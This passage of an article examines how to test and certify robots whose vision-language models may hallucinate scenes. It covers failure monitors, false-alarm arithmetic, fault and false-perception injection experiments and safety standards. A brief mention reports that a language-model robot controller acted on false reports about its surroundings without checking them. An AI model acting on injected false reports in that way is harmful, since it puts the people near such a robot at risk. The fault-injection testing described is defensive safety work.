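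The formula also needs a list of failure modes. Engineers go through a machine part by part, write down how each part can fail, and estimate whether a test would detect it. For a VLM, a single coverage figure for "missed object" would mean little, because a depth check can reveal a steel bowl that the VLM missed but fails on a glass one. The developer would have to split the entry by material, lighting and clutter, with no obvious place to stop.

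Failure rates also have to be stable. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating the rate of dangerous failures, uses a model in which components fail at constant rates, and ISO leaves users to check that this assumption fits their system. It often fits electronics reasonably well, but the error rates of robot models change with the wording of the prompt, the scene and the model version.

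*OGAM* (2026) shows how wording affects four VLAs. All four completed ten tasks with the standard instructions. With reworded instructions and the same scenes and starting positions, success fell to 92% for π0.5 and 48% for OpenVLA. These rates measure success on whole tasks, so they do not show how often the VLAs misread the scene.

The rate also depends on the scene. *StopWatch* (2026) tested a robot that searches buildings for a named object. The robot's perception model reliably reported beds and couches that were in view, but did worst with small or thin objects such as hangers, bottles and books. A rate measured in a bedroom would therefore be too optimistic for a kitchen.

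*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compared three VLMs as monitors for a robot closing a box. GPT-4o was the most reliable, while the other two had trouble judging the robot's progress. All three models are now old, but a coverage figure still applies to only one version of one model, so a developer who switches to a new version has to measure it again.

Finally, the tests have to resemble actual use. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) describes three failures on a real robot, all with valid plans. In one, the perception software could not find a bottle under the room's lighting. In another, the robot failed to identify a person within 30 seconds, even though the person was in view the whole time. Both runs would have passed a test of planning alone.

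### Nine true alarms and fifty false ones

Suppose the kitchen robot uses 1,000 scene descriptions a day and 1% of them are wrong. Its detector catches 90% of the wrong descriptions and raises a false alarm for 5% of the right ones. Each day, it flags nine wrong descriptions and misses one. It also flags about 50 of the 990 right ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

| Wrong descriptions | False alarm rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
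|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |

The second row shows that if a better VLM makes fewer errors but the detector stays the same, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false.

In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If the person supervising the kitchen robot did the same, they would act on only one or two of the nine true alarms. A detected error counts toward diagnostic coverage only if it leads to a safe response, so coverage would fall from 90% to about 14%, even if every error were dangerous and every alarm came in time.

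Hospitals have had a problem with unnecessary alarms for years. In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported an estimate that 85% to 99% of medical device alarms required no clinical action. It warned that staff become desensitised and may turn alarms down or off. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) cites research showing that people who serve as the fallback for automated driving often respond late and become less vigilant.

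The robot should therefore handle most alarms itself, for example by taking another picture, and involve a person only if the doubt remains. Predicting a failure correctly is of little use if the robot can no longer prevent it. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a monitor together with the intervention it triggers. Its method returns the robot and its policy to a saved state and measures whether an intervention there would help.

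Published false alarm rates are often per task, so they can look better or worse than the one in this example. The monitor in *OGAM*, which checks whether a VLA's attention is on the right object, caught 87% to 100% of failed runs and stopped 3% to 5% of successful ones. At those rates, a robot that would otherwise complete 50 tasks a day would have about two false stops, which is tolerable. Adding detectors can increase the number of false alarms. In the box-closing test, two detectors together caught every failure but had a combined false alarm rate of 13%.

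### What a test without failures proves

If a robot passes N independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/N (the rule of three). A robot with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^N chance of passing every test, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. If its failure rate were higher, the chance would be less than 5%.

If a model describes 300 scenes without a dangerous error, its rate of such errors is probably below 1%. At 1,000 descriptions a day, it could still make almost ten dangerous errors daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 descriptions without one. The descriptions would also have to be independent. A thousand pictures of the same shelf may count as little more than one test, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

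Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when they include failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a 13% false alarm rate for its monitor on a real robot, which is one false alarm in eight successful attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 50%.

### Fault injection

Rare errors take a long time to appear on their own, so engineers also cause faults deliberately and observe whether the system detects and survives them. This is called fault injection. It can show what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault will occur in use.

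Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, injected faults into a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked area. Llama 3, a language model, planned half of the 150 episodes, and a simple scripted program planned the other half. Each pair of episodes had the same starting position and fault.

| Condition | Scripted planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
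| Delayed sensor data | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Delay and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Excluding episodes with corrupted plans, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes, or 23 of 50 if episodes without a fault are also excluded. Both succeeded and failed in the same episodes. This is a good reason not to blame a language model for every dropped block, but the equal scores are not surprising, because both planners had to produce the same short sequence of movements and neither could do anything about a block that slipped.

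The sensor delay was also a mild test. Joy requested delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had only half a second of history. The delayed data put the block 2.5 cm too high, which was within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 cm.

The corrupted plans had missing entries or broken syntax. A format check rejected them before the arm moved, which stopped the task safely. The scripted planner passed this test because it never writes its plan as text, so the corruption could not affect it. The test therefore measures the format check more than the quality of either planner.

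The experiment covered one task and one language model, with only five runs for each fault at each strength. It also did not include a confident false description. A plan to clear away an imaginary mug can have valid syntax, so a format check would accept it.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer to such an error in *EAST*. They injected eight kinds of fault into simulated two-armed robots, including masking the target in the camera image and swapping the roles of objects in the instruction. After each run, a program checked separately whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had broken a safety rule. In 82 runs, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule, for example by letting go of an object with one arm before the other was ready to take it. A developer who counted only completed tasks would have recorded these runs as successes. However, the robots'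 models produce movements directly, so the researchers had no scene description to falsify.

*HEAL*'s mismatched prompts tested only what planners wrote, not what a running robot did with their plans. *RIPA* (2026), a security study, found that a language-model robot controller acted on false reports about its surroundings without checking them against other evidence.

### Injecting false perceptions

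Nascimento and colleagues injected false perceptions directly, but into a simulated car rather than a language-model robot. The car had to cross a street through gaps between five other vehicles. The researchers altered the list of vehicle positions after the perception software produced it and before the controller received it, so they did not need to simulate the cause of each error. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with injection switched on.

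| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| A whole region is invisible | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated, as by a misaligned camera | 2.5 times |
| An invented vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| The information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

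Missing a vehicle was more dangerous than detecting one that wasn't there, but a false detection still doubled the odds of a collision, so a developer can't assume that false obstacles only waste time. The length of a delay also mattered, since a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision while one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect.

These figures probably understate the danger of an error that actually occurs. In many simulations, the program injected the error only with a set probability, sometimes as low as 1%, so some runs in the "injected" group contained no error.

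The same detail casts doubt on another result. The average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 m to 7.0 m with injection switched on. But the drop was nearly the same when the probability of an error was 1% (1.62 m) as when it was 50% (1.77 m). If the errors had caused the whole reduction, rare errors should have had a much smaller effect, so something else may have differed between the two groups of runs. The collision figures look more plausible because error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision.

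The car's controller followed fixed rules, and the test used a single intersection. But the method should also suit the kitchen robot, because its scene description is also a list passed between programs. A developer could add a mug to the list, delete a bowl or change "bleach" to "water", and record whether a check stops the robot before any harm occurs. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes another realistic error to inject, in which a VLM reports that the robot is already holding a book that is only near the gripper, so the planner leaves out the grasp.

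Such a test should include real glass objects, because the depth camera would still detect a steel bowl that the developer had deleted from the list. The developer also needs runs without injected errors to count false alarms. If the checks catch 90 of 100 injected errors in time, they probably catch between 83% and 94% of errors of that kind. To estimate the remaining risk, the developer would multiply the share of errors not caught in time by how often such errors occur in use, which other tests have to measure.

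### What safety standards ask of perception

Machine builders in Europe usually start with ISO 12100, a standard for assessing risks. If an electronic system has to reduce a risk, they design it according to ISO 13849 or IEC 62061. Robots also have their own standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. The saw needs level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The requirement applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor that detects the danger to the part that stops the machine. If a laser scanner stops a robot arm when a person approaches, the scanner and the rest of the system must together meet the required level. The same would apply to a VLM if the developer relied on its description to keep people safe.

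The kitchen robot would fall far short of level d. One missed error a day is about 42,000 per million hours. Even if only one in a thousand of these could injure someone, the rate would be 42 per million hours, or 42 times the limit. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a robot meets the limit would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to reach that total, and a new version of the VLM could mean starting again.

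Developers can avoid much of this by giving the safety function to something simpler, such as a scanner or a limit on the arm's force. That works for collisions, but handling the jug of bleach safely would still depend on a person confirming its contents.

The standards also set rules for software, including written requirements, modular design, testing and control of changes. A developer can document how a VLM performed in tests, but cannot inspect its billions of parameters as separate modules. According to Lundteigen, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, adds rules on autonomous machines, people working with machines and the safe use of AI.

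### A research agenda for whole systems

In October 2026, fourteen researchers set out what would be needed to certify machines that use large general-purpose models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that engineers should seek assurance for the whole system instead of trying to prove that the model is correct. The researchers identify four challenges:

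- **Requirements:** turning phrases such as "maintain a safe distance" into conditions that a program can test.
- **Scene descriptions:** making sure that the symbols a planner uses match the physical world.
- **Evidence:** combining proofs, test results and monitoring records without treating them as equally strong.
- **Changes:** keeping the safety case valid when the model or its surroundings change.

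The second challenge is the closest to perceptual hallucination. If a scene graph leaves out a pedestrian, a planner can reason correctly and still choose a dangerous action. The researchers propose that each entry should record its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, and that components should be able to report "unknown". In the kitchen, the entry for the jug might then read "water, guessed from appearance", and the pouring skill could reject it.

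Such labels help only if they are accurate, and a VLM can be confident and wrong. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds set through testing are evidence, not guarantees, and that a change in conditions can invalidate them. They suggest that after a model update, engineers could retest only the parts of the safety case that depend on the model. If every later step uses the VLM's descriptions, that could be most of the safety case.

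The agenda starts with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as testing a specification for contradictions or verifying a small guardrail component. It then moves to complete systems made of several components, and after that to robots with a safety case that engineers update during operation. Direct verification of the large models comes last, beginning with small or specialised ones. The researchers regard proving the behaviour of an unrestricted general-purpose model as a distant goal and do not think developers should have to wait for it before using such models in machines.
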